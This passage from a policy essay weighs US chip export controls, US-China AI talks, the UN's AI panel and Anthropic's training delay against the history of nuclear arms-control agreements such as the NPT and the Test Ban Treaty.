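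The controls may have strengthened Huawei at home. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to rise to about $12 billion, from $7.5 billion in 2025. It also reports Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Argentina similarly began enriching uranium in the 1970s after an American law cut off its supply. However, China's own limits on H20 imports also helped Huawei, and Huawei's output is still far too small to replace the chips China cannot buy.

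It is harder to tell whether the controls have held back China's AI models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. Ahmed attributes it to export controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Lower revenue may matter too, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. In studying nuclear sanctions, Miller could compare many countries that depended on the United States to different degrees, but the chip controls have only one main target.

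Even if the controls caused the whole gap, nine months is a short delay. It could matter a great deal in a race, or if the leading country used the time to make its systems safer. But the NPT aimed to keep countries from ever having the bomb, whereas with a nine-month lag China still develops each new capability.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a new dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of the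 conversation differ. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

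| Commitment | Where it appears | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | American announcement, September | Yes, by whether meetings take place |
| Channel for AI incidents | American announcement, September | Partly, but a government can keep an incident secret |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | No, since neither side has defined them |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account, November | No, without a definition of control |
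| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks, November | No, since outsiders cannot see how a decision was made |

None of these commitments limits what either country may build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 is a good precedent for the incident channel, since it reduced the risk of misunderstanding without removing any weapons. Two months later, the same governments signed a test ban that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. Negotiators in the AI talks have not yet identified anything as easy to monitor.

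### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their terms are set out in a written resolution, unlike the promises made in Shenzhen. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's benefits and risks in an annual report. The Assembly scheduled meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or require a government to do anything.

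Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, credit the UN with considerable effort but find that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. They worry that decisions by consensus will produce only what the least willing country accepts, a recurring problem at the NPT's review conferences.

A scientific panel could still help governments prepare for an agreement. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and negotiations on a test ban began that October. The UN panel has a much broader subject than those scientists, who had a narrow technical question about verification, and checking compliance is not part of its job.

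### Restraint by companies

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model so that it could improve security and alignment. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, by six weeks or more, until January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

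The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's pause has little effect if its rivals continue, and nobody outside Anthropic has a formal right to check that it is keeping its word. Similar promises about nuclear weapons have worked, notably Bush's withdrawal of short-range weapons in 1991, but that withdrawal had a much greater effect because Gorbachev matched it. It is too soon to tell whether Anthropic's competitors will follow.

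AI companies might also fear being sued. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

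The suit is only an allegation, but it points to a legal risk that governments don't face when they agree to build fewer missiles. If companies agree to train fewer models, customers may sue them for restricting supply, and a court may ask whether they are protecting the public or their profits. A law or treaty that imposed the same limit on all the companies would largely avoid this problem.

### Do strong agreements need a crisis?

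Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI coordination may become possible only after a disaster. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not let outsiders examine its models. A crisis could change this by making inaction look worse than cooperation and by weakening those who would normally block a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the bank rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis and the nuclear safety conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident.

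They recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, agreeing which risks are unacceptable and preparing ways to shut down a dangerous model, because they think governments do best when the institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. A crisis alone may not be enough, since governments responded to COVID-19 in a disjointed way and attention soon moves on.

The nuclear and trafficking agreements fit the argument unevenly:

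| Agreement | Possible trigger | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions on nuclear accidents, September 1986 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 10 months |
| NPT, July 1968 | China's first test, October 1964 | Nearly 4 years |
| Additional Protocol, May 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | About 6 years |
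| Palermo Protocol, December 2000 | No single crisis | – |

The Additional Protocol is the best match among the later agreements. Governments learned from Iraq's secret nuclear programme that inspectors needed wider powers, and the IAEA already existed to use them. Yet the protocol took six years to agree, and countries could decline to join.

The NPT fits this pattern less well. Ireland proposed such a treaty in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961, before either the Cuban missile crisis or China's first nuclear test. China's test made the problem more urgent, but the superpowers were also responding to a longer-running concern about a West German bomb. The Palermo Protocol had no comparable trigger. The Mafia's murder of two Italian judges in 1992 gave momentum to the protocol's parent convention and is one reason governments signed the convention in Palermo, but the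 murders had little to do with trafficking in persons.

The INF Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections in the history of arms control, yet it owed more to a new Soviet leader than to any disaster. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the greatest shock of all, led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. Both cases count against the argument that strong agreements come from disasters, although the Palermo Protocol, arguably the weakest of these agreements, fits it.

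Starting from successful agreements and looking back for a crisis also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Wars, accidents and scandals are common enough that at least one will have happened in the six years before almost any treaty. A fairer test would start with the crises and count how many led to an agreement. Nobody has done this systematically for dangerous technologies.

The government issued the chip rule in November 2026, within weeks of new revelations about Megaspeed, a small example of a new control coinciding with a scandal. But lawyers had expected parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the scandal may have affected its timing and scope more than its existence. The government also acted alone and didn't need any rival's consent.

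Waiting for a crisis before negotiating a treaty is reasonable only if the world can recover from that crisis. A financial crash caused by AI might frighten governments and still leave them able to negotiate, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, losing control of it would kill everyone.

### Judging a policy after four years

The scale of chip smuggling is poor evidence that the chip controls cannot improve. The controls are now about as old as the NPT was in 1974, and most of what strengthened that treaty came later. Four years after it took effect, the NPT looked like a failure. India had just exploded a nuclear device, West Germany, Italy and Japan had not ratified the treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not exist.

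An early lack of reported problems can be equally misleading. Routine inspections in Iraq found nothing wrong for years while its secret weapons programme went on. If the US-China dialogue goes a few years without a reported incident, that could mean the two countries are being careful, or that neither is telling the other what has gone wrong.
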